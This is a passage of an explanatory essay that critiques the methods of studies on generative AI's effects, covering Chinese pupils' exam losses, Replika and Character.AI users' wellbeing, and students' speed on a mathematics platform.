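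The Italian authority had also blocked the companion app Replika over risks to minors, according to an article listed with Garante Privacy's April 2023 press release, *ChatGPT*. That block would have suited a study of loneliness better than the ChatGPT block, since people use Replika for company.

The nearest thing to such a study looked at a change to Replika rather than a ban. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied what happened after the company removed erotic role play from the app in early 2023. Some users felt that their companion had become someone else, and mourned it. But they still had a chatbot, so this was the effect of losing a particular companion rather than of going without a chatbot.

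Withdrawing an AI model raises the same difficulty. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who were fond of the old model could still talk to ChatGPT. Companies also tend to withdraw a model everywhere at once, which leaves no country that still has it for comparison.

### The same ban today

ChatGPT had few rivals in Europe in April 2023, and it ran on GPT-3.5 or, for paying users, GPT-4. If a government blocked it now, most people could open another chatbot within a minute. Suppose that 30% of users get round the block and 80% of the rest switch. A true effect of −10 would then show up among users as

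−10 × 0.7 × 0.2 = −1.4

More people use chatbots now, which would help a little if the ban were repeated. If 10% of Italians used ChatGPT in 2023 and 30% of them got round the ban, 7% of the population lost access to chatbots. If 50% used it today, 30% of them got round a new ban and 80% of the rest switched to another chatbot, the share left without one would again be 7% (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07). But those 7% would mostly be people who didn't care enough to switch, so a study of them would have the selection problem the experiment was supposed to avoid and would reveal little about people who rely on a chatbot.

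Blocking every chatbot at once would prevent people from switching between them. A government that wanted to remove AI altogether would also have to deal with search summaries, AI features in office software and models people run on their own computers.

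## A Chinese county's pupils: those who took up AI compared with those who never did

Italy's ban took ChatGPT away from a whole country at once, but no researcher seems to have been tracking what Italians learned or how they felt. In one county in central China, pupils took up AI gradually while their schools recorded their homework and exams. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) used the roughly 5,000 pupils who never took up AI, about a fifth of the total, as a control group. They concluded that AI had raised the other pupils' homework scores and sharply lowered their exam results.

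### Three school years and one questionnaire

The county has more than a million people, and its annual output per person is slightly less than $6,000. In late June 2025 its education bureau surveyed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, or 90% of the county's secondary school pupils. The rest mostly live in remote villages. Teachers sent the questionnaire through class group chats. Pupils reported when they had first used generative AI and how many hours a week they used it now. To help them remember, teachers told them to look up the date they had registered with each AI app.

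Everything else came from official records. Pupils sat closed-book exams every month in seven or nine subjects. They also handed in weekly homework through a website that logged when they opened and submitted each assignment. Strömberg and colleagues rescaled all the marks to make 100 the average for pupils who were not using AI, so a 20% loss is a fall from 100 to 80.

The records cover 30 school months, from September 2022 to June 2025. But the bureau could supply marks only from each pupil's current school, so only the 8,466 pupils in grades 9 and 12 have marks for all three years, while pupils in grades 7 and 10 have marks for one.

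The share of pupils who reported using AI rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80% in June 2025. It stayed low throughout 2023 and grew fastest from September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. Pupils chose their own tools, most often DeepSeek and a chatbot called Doubao.

### How never-users supply the missing marks

Strömberg and colleagues used a version of difference-in-differences for people who start at different times. They grouped pupils by the month they started using AI, took each group's score from the month before as its baseline, and compared the change from that baseline with the change among never-users over the same period.

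Suppose that pupils who started using AI in October 2024 averaged 100 in September and 79 in March, while never-users fell from 100 to 99 because the March exams were harder. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −21 − (−1), or −20. The researchers repeated this calculation for every starting month and averaged the results by how long pupils had been using AI.

Pupils started using AI at different times, which helps separate its effect from that of a hard exam or a change of teachers, because such events come before some pupils start and after others do. But older regression methods also compare new users with pupils who started earlier, whose scores may still be falling because of AI. If the earlier group falls from 90 to 80 while the new users fall from 100 to 90, that comparison shows no effect, although both groups lost ten points. Comparing new users with pupils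 who never used AI avoids this problem. When Strömberg and colleagues tried the older kind of regression, the estimated average loss in monthly exams over all the months after starting shrank from 13% to 10%.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of AI | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% | 6 to 10 months |
| Time per assignment | −19 minutes (from 64 to about 45) | 6 to 10 months |
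| Monthly exams | −20% | 6 to 10 months |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | Two years or more |
| College entrance exam | −18% | Two years or more |
| Either entrance exam | −7% | Any |

The loss in monthly exam scores grew for about six months and then levelled off. It amounts to 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil in a class of 55 from 28th place to about 51st if none of the others used AI.

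### Why the average entrance-exam loss is only 7%

Monthly exams test what pupils have just been taught, but entrance exams cover several years of material. A pupil who first used AI in January 2025 had learned most of that material without AI. Most users had started recently, so the average loss among users was still small in June 2025. For example, if a fifth of users had lost 24% and the rest 3%, the average would be about 7%.

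The 7% is the estimated harm to the average user by June 2025, while the larger figures are for pupils who started by mid-2023. Riley (2026) confused the two in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* when he wrote that "overall student performance" had fallen by 24% on the high-school entrance exam. The average for all pupils who took that exam in 2025, including those who never used AI, was about 5% below the non-users' level.

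Recent users may never lose as much as early users did. Pupils who had used AI for five months were about 25% behind in early 2023 but 16% behind by June 2025, perhaps because teachers and pupils had adapted. Early users were also more likely to have been in the top third of pupils before AI, and that third lost more in monthly exams (24%) than the bottom third (16%).

The entrance-exam estimates are also less reliable than the monthly ones. Each pupil sat the exam only once, so nobody can check whether the two groups' scores were moving in parallel before some pupils took up AI. The researchers instead used each pupil's last monthly exam before starting AI as the "before" score, so the estimates compare marks from two different kinds of exam. It is reassuring that, among pupils who took the college entrance exam in 2025, later AI users and never-users had differed by only 0.1 points on the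 high-school entrance exam in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

### Pupils who kept their homework time

Pupils without AI rarely finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, but 81% of those who had used AI for more than five months did. They got very high homework marks and very low exam marks, as one would expect if AI was doing the homework. Half of these longer-term users took less than 45 minutes, which Strömberg and colleagues call "full homework outsourcing".

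The other 19% took between 50 and 65 minutes. They were probably using AI, because their homework marks were higher than those of pupils without AI who took equally long. The two groups' exam marks were similar. In *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, Henkel (2026) suggests that the 19% used AI as a tool to help them.

That may be right, but 55 minutes is fast for a pupil without AI and slow for a pupil with it, so matching on time pairs the less diligent members of one group with the most diligent of the other. Suppose pupils without AI score 100 if they take 64 minutes and 96 if they take 55. A pupil who took up AI, cut their time from 64 minutes to 55 and fell from 100 to 96 would score the same as the non-users who take 55 minutes, and the comparison would miss their loss. The abstract accordingly reports "small learning losses" for this group rather than none.

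Pupils also chose how long to spend on homework after they had started using AI. Those who kept working may have had stricter parents or cared more about learning. Their marks before AI were about average, so they probably weren't simply better pupils, but this doesn't rule out stricter parents. Strömberg and colleagues warn against reading the link between homework time and exam marks as causal, and doubt that making everyone spend longer on homework would necessarily restore what was lost.

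The same caution applies to the figures for hours of use. Pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. Heavier use may do more damage, but pupils who were losing interest in school may also have handed more of their work to AI.

Contractor and Reyes report a similar split in the October 2026 version of their paper on American undergraduates. These students also chose how to use AI, and the gains from it lasted among those who used it as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them.

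### How alike were the two groups?

American adults who avoid chatbots are older, poorer and more distrustful of AI than those who use them. The county's never-users were much more like its users, at least in the characteristics measured. Before adoption, the two groups' average exam marks differed by about 0.2% and moved in parallel. The groups differed by more than 0.1 SD on only one of more than 30 background characteristics, which included sex, grade and ethnicity. The exception was parents' occupation, as 16% of users and 12.5% of never-users had parents in knowledge-based jobs such as teaching or office work.

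The income figures look unreliable. According to the records, about three quarters of the families had less than 1,000 yuan ($140) a month to live on, which is hard to believe in a county that produces nearly $500 a month per person. The similarity in income between the two groups therefore means little. The records also leave out things that might explain why a teenager never tried AI when four in five others did, such as not having a phone or having parents who check homework.

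Differences of this kind would cancel out only if they stayed constant. A pupil who gets a first smartphone might take up AI, games and short videos in the same month, and the estimated effect of AI would then include the effects of the games and videos.

Pupils might also have lied about using AI. The education bureau sent the questionnaire through their teachers, and pupils who copied homework from a chatbot had a reason to deny it. If some of the reported never-users did use AI, the estimated harm would be too small. The homework logs suggest that there were few such pupils, because never-users kept spending about 64 minutes on homework and their marks stayed level. Few studies of chatbots have had an independent check like this on whether the control group avoided AI.

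Teachers write the monthly exams, and a teacher whose class was struggling might have made them easier. Strömberg and colleagues therefore looked at county-wide exams, in which all pupils in a grade answer the same questions. These exams, available for grades 9 and 12, showed a loss of 23%, slightly more than the monthly exams did.

Spillover is harder to rule out. Classmates who no longer do their homework might distract the pupils who still do, or teachers might slow down for everyone. If so, never-users in classes with many AI users should have done worse than never-users in classes with few. The estimated difference between a class where everyone else used AI and one where nobody did was −1.1 points (95% interval about −3.3 to 1.1). Even a loss of 3.3 points would be small compared with a loss of 20.

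But this test depends on differences between classes. If teachers throughout the county slowed down in the same month, never-users in every class would have done worse at the same time, and the regression would have counted the change as part of the general trend. The estimated 20% loss would then be too small.

### Could something else have lowered the marks?

In the World Bank article, the economist Gabriel Demombynes points out that a parent's departure could both lead a pupil to use AI and lower their marks. He thinks such shocks could mean the true effect is somewhat smaller than the estimate, but that they probably account for very little of the estimate.

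Strömberg and colleagues reply that if shocks of this size were common, they would also show up among pupils without AI. They count only five non-users whose average mark fell by more than 20% over six months. Pupils who suffer a shock might start using AI and so leave the group of non-users, but hardly anyone used AI in 2022 and 2023. A pupil whose parent left in those years, or who got a first phone, would usually have stayed a non-user, and the fall in marks would be in the data.

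The homework results support them too. An unhappy or distracted pupil should get worse homework marks, and these pupils' marks rose.

By a rough calculation, a shock could explain little of the 20-point fall. According to a note in the paper's appendix, only 4 of 212,370 observations of pupils not affected by AI show a fall of 12 points or more. If such changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 3 points, and the worst 5% of them average a fall of about 6. So even if every user had started using AI just as a fall in that worst 5% began, the shock would account for only about 6 of the 20 points.

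The note also contradicts the main text, because five pupils can't have fallen by more than 20 points if only four observations fell by 12 or more. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, since both counts are tiny.

It is puzzling that almost none of the county's non-users saw their average marks fall much, for any reason. Strömberg and colleagues report that in single subjects, about 4% of non-users' records show a fall as large as the estimated effect. If both figures describe the same kind of change, that rate should produce well over a hundred falls of 12 points in the average of seven to nine subjects, even if a pupil's marks in different subjects moved independently. There should be more still if illness or a parent's departure lowers a pupil's marks in every subject at once. There may be an innocent explanation in how the bureau or the researchers standardised the marks. Until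 someone else has worked through the raw data, the reply to the objection about such shocks depends on marks that are steadier than one would expect for teenagers.

### A loss several times the usual size

Demombynes calls 1.4 SD "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research. He compares it with a well-known trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria, where the gain was 0.31 SD, less than a quarter as large.

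Part of the contrast comes from measuring in standard deviations. Averages over many subjects vary less between pupils than marks in one subject, because good and bad subjects partly cancel out, so the same loss in points is a larger number of standard deviations. In mathematics alone, pupils lost 22%, or 0.84 SD, which is still nearly three times the size of the Nigerian gain.

The Chinese loss in mathematics was more than four times the 0.19 SD loss in the Turkish school trial. Strömberg and colleagues point out that the losses they found resemble the Turkish trial's 17%, but these are percentages of an average mark, which depend on how hard the exam is. The Turkish pupils used AI for a few sessions and the Chinese pupils for months, so a larger loss is not surprising in itself.

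The lost homework time also seems too small to explain the drop in marks. Pupils spent about 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on their main assignments, or 5% to 6% of their total study time, yet their marks fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest two reasons. Working through problems teaches more than most other kinds of study, and pupils who let AI do their weekend homework probably also used it for smaller tasks during the week. Pupils who have not practised last week's algebra may also follow less of this week's lesson. All three explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much each contributed.

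The loss, whatever its exact size, has attracted attention because there is so little comparable evidence. Riley cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education that found credible causal evidence in only 20. Outside criticism has been mild so far. Henkel lists three limitations: pupils reported their own AI use, the website measured homework time only indirectly, and the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. The last limitation applies mainly to the monthly exams, since provincial panels write the entrance exams and two people mark each written answer on them without knowing whose it is.

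No replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A replication would need another place with frequent exams, digital homework records and plenty of pupils who had never used AI. Frequent exams and digital records are easy to find in China, but pupils who have never used AI are becoming rare. A study that began in this county now might have few of them left by the time it finished.

### When did they start?

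The calculation depends on knowing the month each pupil started using AI. Strömberg and colleagues could not check whether pupils had looked up their registration dates, and some were trying to recall events from more than two years earlier.

Pupils may misreport when they started using AI, and a date that is too late distorts the results differently from one that is too early. Suppose AI immediately lowers marks by 20 points. If pupils report starting three months later than they did, their marks will appear to fall before they took up AI. There is no such fall in the data, so this error can't have been common. If half of them instead give the date they registered but began using the app three months later, the average loss will be 10 points for three months and then 20. The harm would seem to build up gradually even though it was immediate for each pupil. Strömberg and colleagues accept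 that this could explain part of the six-month build-up. It would not change the size of the full loss.

A third kind of error would be harder to spot. Pupils answered in June 2025, when they already knew their marks. Someone who remembered doing badly since the spring might have concluded that they started relying on AI then. Such errors can't create a fall in marks, but they could move the reported starting dates closer to real falls and make the break look sharper than it was.

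Pupils' memories are a better guide to when they started using AI than the homework logs would be. If the researchers counted each pupil as a user from the first month in which their homework time dropped below 50 minutes, they would be choosing the date by looking at one of the outcomes. A pupil who rushed through homework during an illness would count as a new AI user, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the bad exam result that followed to AI.

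Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) argue in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that a 2025 paper in *Science* made this kind of mistake. The study examined whether researchers publish more after they start using AI to write. It used an AI-text detector on the abstracts of papers posted online, and dated each researcher's adoption to the first month in which the detector flagged at least one of their abstracts.

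Suppose the detector is useless and flags each paper at random with probability p. The chance that a researcher who posts n papers in a month gets at least one flag is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper has a 20% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in a month is 20% with one paper and 67% with five. Researchers will therefore seem to adopt AI in months when they post many papers. The months before that will tend to have fewer papers than usual, because by definition none of their papers was flagged, and that is most likely when there are few. After the first flag, months are no longer selected this way, so output returns to normal.

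If a researcher posts an average of two papers a month, with the number varying at random (as a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts), the expected number in the month before the first flag is 2 × (1 − p), or 1.6. In later months it is 2 again. Output appears to rise by 25% and stay there, although nothing about the researcher has changed.

Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 such researchers 1,000 times, assuming that AI had no effect. A standard test wrongly found a significant increase in 99.8% of cases when they dated adoption by the first flag, and in 4.9% when they chose the dates at random, about the rate expected from a test at the 5% level. They then rebuilt the *Science* analysis from the original listings of papers and replaced the detector's flags with flags unrelated to AI. The percentages below are converted from their average coefficients.

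| What counted as a sign of AI | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| The detector's flag, as in the *Science* paper | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 45% |
| A random flag | 35% |
| The detector's flag, before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

This method makes researchers appear to become more productive after they first use the word "paper". Better statistical methods for staggered starts gave similar results, because the problem is how the date is chosen. Renault and colleagues argue that a rise of this kind is not evidence that AI affects how much researchers publish, though they don't claim that it has no effect.

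The Chinese study avoids this problem because its starting dates come from the pupils, not from their marks. If pupils had tended to start after unusually good or bad months, their scores would have jumped or dipped just before adoption, but they stayed level. Some studies don't use starting dates. One, of an American mathematics platform, compares problems AI can easily solve with problems it can't. For the Chinese pupils, the education bureau could more simply check the dates, without using exam results, by asking a random sample to show a teacher the registration page in their AI app.

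## Reddit and Character.AI: matching companion users with people who do not use them

The Chinese researchers could use exam marks from before pupils took up AI. Nobody keeps such records of loneliness, but some people write about their lives online for years before and after they start using a companion app. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used posts on Reddit, a website of public discussion forums, to compare Replika users with three other groups. They argue that randomly assigning people to use companions would be impractical and unethical, although the trial comparing Replika with word games had done so.

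### Four groups and an invented start date

Yuan and colleagues began with 47,923 posts by 10,643 people in the largest Replika forum, from January 2023 to February 2025. They counted 3,451 of these people as users because they had written "my Replika" or "my Rep". They treated the day each user first posted or commented in any of seven Replika forums as that user's start date, then collected everything the user had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after that date.

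They did the same for three control groups:

- 13,383 people who had posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini
- 13,016 people who had posted in forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant
- 10,055 people from forums about films and cute animals who had not posted about AI assistants

The people in the last group had no start date, so the researchers gave each of them an invented "placebo" date to split their posts into "before" and "after". They drew these dates from the same distribution as the real start dates. If a tenth of Replika users started in a particular month, about a tenth of the placebo dates fell in that month too, so the news and the seasons should affect both groups alike. Each placebo date also had to be a day on which the person had posted.

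The ChatGPT and Alexa groups help narrow down the cause of any difference between Replika users and film fans. Their members had also joined a forum about technology, so comparing Replika users with them helps check whether joining such a forum explains the difference.

The researchers then used each person's first year of posts to estimate a propensity score, the probability that someone who wrote like this belonged to the Replika group. The score drew on how often people posted, which of 500 common words they used, their emotional vocabulary, and how many of their posts sounded lonely, depressed, anxious or suicidal. The researchers sorted everyone into 100 bands by score and kept the 70 with enough people from each group, which left 1,984 Replika users, or 57% of the original group. They then compared people within each band.

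Matching reduced the largest difference between the groups on these characteristics from 0.42 SD to 0.23 SD. The remaining difference is just within the usual limit of 0.25 SD, but more than twice the effect on loneliness in the Stanford trial.

### More lonely posts, or a smaller decline

Yuan and colleagues measured the outcomes with software trained on posts from forums such as r/lonely and r/SuicideWatch. The software classified about 90% of test posts correctly. The table shows the estimated effect of starting to use Replika on how often people's posts showed each outcome, relative to each control group.

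| Type of language | Compared with general chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with people with no sign of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
| Depression | +6% | −5% (not significant) | +15% |
| Anxiety | +2% (not significant) | −20% | +10% (not significant) |
| Focus on relations with others | +10% | +13% | +13% |

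The effect on depression and anxiety depends on who stands in for the missing group. Lonely and suicidal language increased relative to all three.

These percentages are large because such posts are rare. The researchers also ran a difference-in-differences analysis, in which lonely posts rose by 0.44 to 0.58, apparently in percentage points of all posts. That would be about one extra in every 170 to 230 posts. Posts with suicidal language rose by 0.61 to 1.39 on the same measure.

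Posts expressing loneliness hardly became more common among Replika users. The paper lists a change of 0.03 for them, and of −0.43, −0.47 and −0.30 for the control groups. If these are proportional changes, such posts rose by 3% among Replika users and fell by 30% to 47% in the control groups. Both sets of figures would fit if about 1.25% of posts expressed loneliness at the start. Nearly all of the gap comes from the decline in the control groups, although the abstract reports "increases in language about loneliness". Suicidal language rose by 12% among Replika users.

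The matching itself may have caused some of that decline. Suppose 1.2% of a typical Replika user's posts express loneliness every year, compared with 0.6% of a typical film fan's. The researchers would need to match Replika users with film fans who are also at 1.2%. Some of these film fans are always at that level, but others have just had a bad year and will return to normal, so the matched group might average 0.9% the next year. Replika users would then appear to have become lonelier by 0.3 percentage points relative to their matches, even though the app had no effect.

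### What the match leaves out

By definition, none of a Replika user's posts from the first year come from a Replika forum, and at least one from the second year does. Yuan and colleagues do not mention removing these posts before measuring the outcomes. Someone who explains in the forum that loneliness led them to Replika adds a post about loneliness to the second year, even if they now feel better. One such post in every 200 would be enough to produce the whole result.

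Yuan and colleagues date the start of companion use from a person's first forum post, which may come long after their first use. The study period begins just before Replika removed erotic role play in early 2023, so some people probably joined the forums to complain about or mourn a companion they had already had for years. Some of the distress measured may come from losing a companion rather than from having one.

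The control groups probably include companion users too. A film fan who talks to Replika every night but never mentions it on Reddit would be counted as showing no sign of AI use. People may also use general chatbots for company. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in *Digital Companionship* that most participants used Replika for companionship and ChatGPT for assistance, but that the boundary between these uses was "permeable". As with the Chinese pupils, hidden users would make any harm look smaller than it is.

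People who post about their companion are also unusual. Companion users quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) feared that others would look down on them, which is a reason not to post. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents the most involved and vocal users.

The hardest problem is that whatever led someone to a companion may also have changed how they write. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 users, one of whom had lost a partner and chose a celebrity chatbot that resembled her. Someone in that position would probably write more about grief and loneliness with or without an app. Matching on the previous year's posts won't capture a death the week before a user started, and the placebo dates assigned to non-users need not follow any such event. The researchers checked for parallel trends using smoothed curves of the year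 before, but smoothing can hide a bad month just before the start date. They conclude that the study cannot establish "true causality".

### A year on Character.AI

Researchers can also ask people how they feel instead of inferring it from their posts. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a website where people chat with fictional characters and other invented personalities. The 12% who used it mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on wellbeing (95% interval 0.25 to 0.70), apparently on a seven-point scale, than others who used it just as intensively. The survey included no non-users, and the researchers acknowledge that low wellbeing may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots.

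Following people over time should help with that. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and invited them back about a year later. Only 439 returned, mostly because 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment website. About nine in ten of those still active took part.

Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return for the second survey. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second figure leaves out nearly two thirds of the original participants, so the difference doesn't show that users became less satisfied.

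Among those who returned for the second survey, people who reported more intensive chatbot use in that survey had slightly lower wellbeing than others whose wellbeing had been the same in the first. The difference was 0.08 SD for each SD of intensity (95% interval 0.01 to 0.14). Once the model included this later use, use in the first survey did not predict wellbeing a year later. The main result therefore links two things people reported in the same questionnaire, and the year between the surveys does little to show which came first.

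In the earlier survey, more intensive users had higher wellbeing. Dropout may have contributed to the reversal. If people who use chatbots heavily and feel well are the most likely to leave a study, the heavy users who remain will look less happy than heavy users as a whole. The researchers adjusted for starting wellbeing and for each person's estimated chance of returning. This should remove much of the bias, but not any bias from changes in people's lives during the year.

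### The 108 who quit

A quarter of the participants who returned had stopped using Character.AI. They are the study's only non-users, and they chose to stop. The paper says in one place that they gave up Character.AI and in another that they no longer used chatbots. Someone who had switched to ChatGPT would fit only the first description. The researchers set chatbot use to zero for everyone in this group.

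People who quit had used chatbots less intensively from the start, but were about as likely as others to have used them mainly for companionship. Their reasons for quitting could be opposites. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who left Character.AI because they thought it was harming them, had made new friends, or found it too censored. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who quit in grief after an update made their companion colder.

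A teenager who quits a companion chatbot after making friends will probably be less lonely a year later, because of the friends rather than the quitting. Someone who quits in grief may be lonelier than before, which would make quitting look harmful. The average for all quitters depends on how many of each a study includes.

When the researchers left out these 108 quitters, the link between intensity and lower wellbeing grew from 0.08 to 0.12 SD. If wellbeing rose steadily as use fell, the quitters should have had the highest wellbeing, and leaving them out should have weakened the link. Their wellbeing therefore seems to have been lower than that pattern would predict. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the quitters' wellbeing with that of other participants directly, and asking people why they had stopped would have made such a comparison more useful.

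### Which came first?

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, such as for conversation or advice about their lives. Many of the others presumably used chatbots for other purposes.

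A simple analysis of such data fits two equations:

later loneliness = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now

later chatbot use = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now

If d is positive, lonelier people later use chatbots more than their current use would predict. If b is positive, people who use chatbots more are later lonelier than their current loneliness would predict. Folk and Dunn found signs of both when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. They call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

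Loneliness in May cannot have caused chatbot use in January, but something else may have caused both. Suppose somebody loses their job in January and starts talking to a chatbot that week. Their loneliness score rises from 40 to 50 at once, and to 60 by May as former colleagues stop calling. Chatbot use in January then predicts the later 10-point rise without having caused it. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events such as break-ups and moving house, and found that these did not predict more chatbot use. This makes a shared cause less likely, but a questionnaire can't cover everything that makes people lonely.

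Imprecise measurement can also produce a positive b. Suppose that nobody's loneliness changes, that chatbots have no effect, and that lonelier people use them more (a correlation of 0.3). If only 60% of the variation in answers to a single question reflects real loneliness, chatbot use provides extra information about how lonely people are, so it predicts their later answers, with b at about 0.10 SD. If a questionnaire raises that share to 90%, b falls to 0.03. Comparing people only with their own average would remove permanent differences like these, but not a lonely spell lasting several months.

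This could partly explain why the link appeared with the single question and not with the broader measure. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests another explanation, that chatbots affect how isolated people feel more readily than they affect a stable self-image. The article makes a stronger claim than the study, stating that increased chatbot use "led to" increased isolation.

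### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

Researchers can't adjust for something they did not measure, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to erase their result. This is called a sensitivity analysis. Yuan and colleagues do not report one, but their figures allow a rough version. If a distressing event is more common among Replika users than among their matches, the false effect it creates is

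extra share of users who had the event × rise in lonely posts it causes

The event would erase the smallest of the three estimates for loneliness if it produced a difference of 0.44 percentage points between the groups. If it was 10 percentage points more common among Replika users, it would need to raise the share of lonely posts by 4.4 points, or about one post in 23. If it was 20 points more common, it would need to raise the share by only 2.2 points, or about one post in 45. A bereavement or divorce could easily have that effect on what someone writes over a year, so the result for loneliness is fragile.

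For the Character.AI follow-up, the calculation uses correlations. Let r be the correlation between chatbot use and wellbeing that remains after adjusting for everything in the model. A hidden trait with correlations of p with use and q with wellbeing, after the same adjustments, would erase the result if

p × q = r

The published p-value and sample size imply that r is about −0.11. To explain the whole association, a trait such as shyness would need correlations of about 0.33 with heavier use and −0.33 with wellbeing, which are large given that the model already accounts for wellbeing a year earlier. But correlations of only about 0.12 in size would make the result statistically insignificant.

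The study measured one trait that can be compared with this, time spent with other people in person. By the same calculation, that trait has a correlation of about −0.17 with intensity of use and 0.20 with wellbeing. When the researchers added it to the model, the estimate for intensity shrank from −0.08 to −0.06 SD and was no longer significant (p = 0.074).

Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that talking to chatbots more leads people to see less of others, which makes them feel worse. But if people turned to chatbots because they already had less company, the apparent harm from chatbots would also disappear once the researchers accounted for time with others. Their sensitivity analysis does not settle which explanation is right, because it varies only the timing of chatbot use and how accurately people reported it. They measured time with other people only in the second survey. Asking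 about it in the first as well would have shown whether heavy users started out with less company.

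## A mathematics platform: comparing problems instead of people

Hidden differences between users and non-users matter less if researchers compare tasks instead of people. Even when every student has a chatbot, some homework problems are easier to hand over to it than others. If AI is changing how students work, the change should be largest on the problems that are easiest to hand over, and the others can serve as the control group.

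Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, applied this idea to ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require reading a plot and manipulating it on the screen. Students in the same courses do both kinds, so having a strict parent or no phone, which might distinguish AI users from never-users in the Chinese county, should affect their work on both.

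### Eleven quarters of word problems

The records cover 3.2 million interactions from mid-2015 to September 2025, from grade 5 (age 10 or so) to college algebra. Rismanchian and colleagues fitted this equation:

Y(j, q) = d(j) + t(q) + β × W(j) × T(q) + error

Y(j, q) is the average logarithm of the time students spent on topic j in quarter q. The term d(j) allows for some topics always taking longer than others, and t(q) for anything that speeds up or slows down all topics in the same quarter. W(j) is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems. T(q) is 0 until ChatGPT's release and then counts the quarters since. This is difference-in-differences with topics in place of people, and β is the extra change in time on word problems each quarter. After eleven quarters the total is

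e^(11β) − 1

For college students β was −0.0284, which gives a fall of about 27%.

| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| Grade 5 | −1.3% (no detectable change) | −8.8% to +6.7% |

Rismanchian and colleagues suggest that older students changed more because they do more of their work alone and have freer access to AI. That is plausible, but the interval for grade 5 is wide enough to include a fall nearly as large as the one in middle school.

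The figures in the table are the autumn 2025 endpoints of a fitted straight line. In a model with a single drop at ChatGPT's release, the average fall since then is 10% for college and 14% for high school. Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems. If that trend would have continued without ChatGPT, the falls by autumn 2025 were larger than the table shows, at 36% for college and 37% for high school.

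A small share of very short attempts could produce the 27% fall even if the typical student worked no faster, because averages of logarithms are very sensitive to extremely short times. Suppose one attempt in eight took 20 seconds instead of four minutes because the student pasted the problem into a chatbot, and nothing else changed. The study's measure would fall by 27%, but the total time spent would fall by only 11%. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the researchers believe that some students who spend only seconds on a problem are pulling the average down.

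### What happens when someone is watching

If students were getting better at word problems, they should also be faster in a supervised exam. Rismanchian and colleagues checked this with the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide what mathematics course a new student can take. Students usually take it first at home, practise on the platform, and then take it again. Only some of the tests are supervised, in a campus testing centre.

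| Change since ChatGPT on word problems, relative to graph problems | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | about 0% (−3.0% to +3.1%) | −11.6% (−16.3% to −6.5%) |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% (−44% to −2%) | +85% |

The result for time is based on 12.2 million responses and is hard to explain without outside help. Supervision also stops people from phoning a friend or searching the web, but neither became much easier in late 2022. The check compares times on a placement test, but the falls of 27% and 31% come from learning sessions, none of which had a supervised version. The check shows that students take shortcuts in unsupervised tests, and makes it likely that they do so in homework too.

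The odds of a correct answer come from much less data. The placement test chooses most questions based on how the student has done so far, which would distort a comparison over time. Rismanchian and colleagues therefore used only the one question in 30 that the platform assigns at random. Nobody assigned students to use AI or go without it.

Odds are also easy to misread. A student who answers 80% of questions correctly has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 25% makes them 3 to 1, or 75% correct. FutureEd reports that correct answers fell from about 80% to about 60% and equates this with a 25% reduction in the odds, but that drop would cut the odds by more than 60%.

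### How solid is the loss of knowledge?

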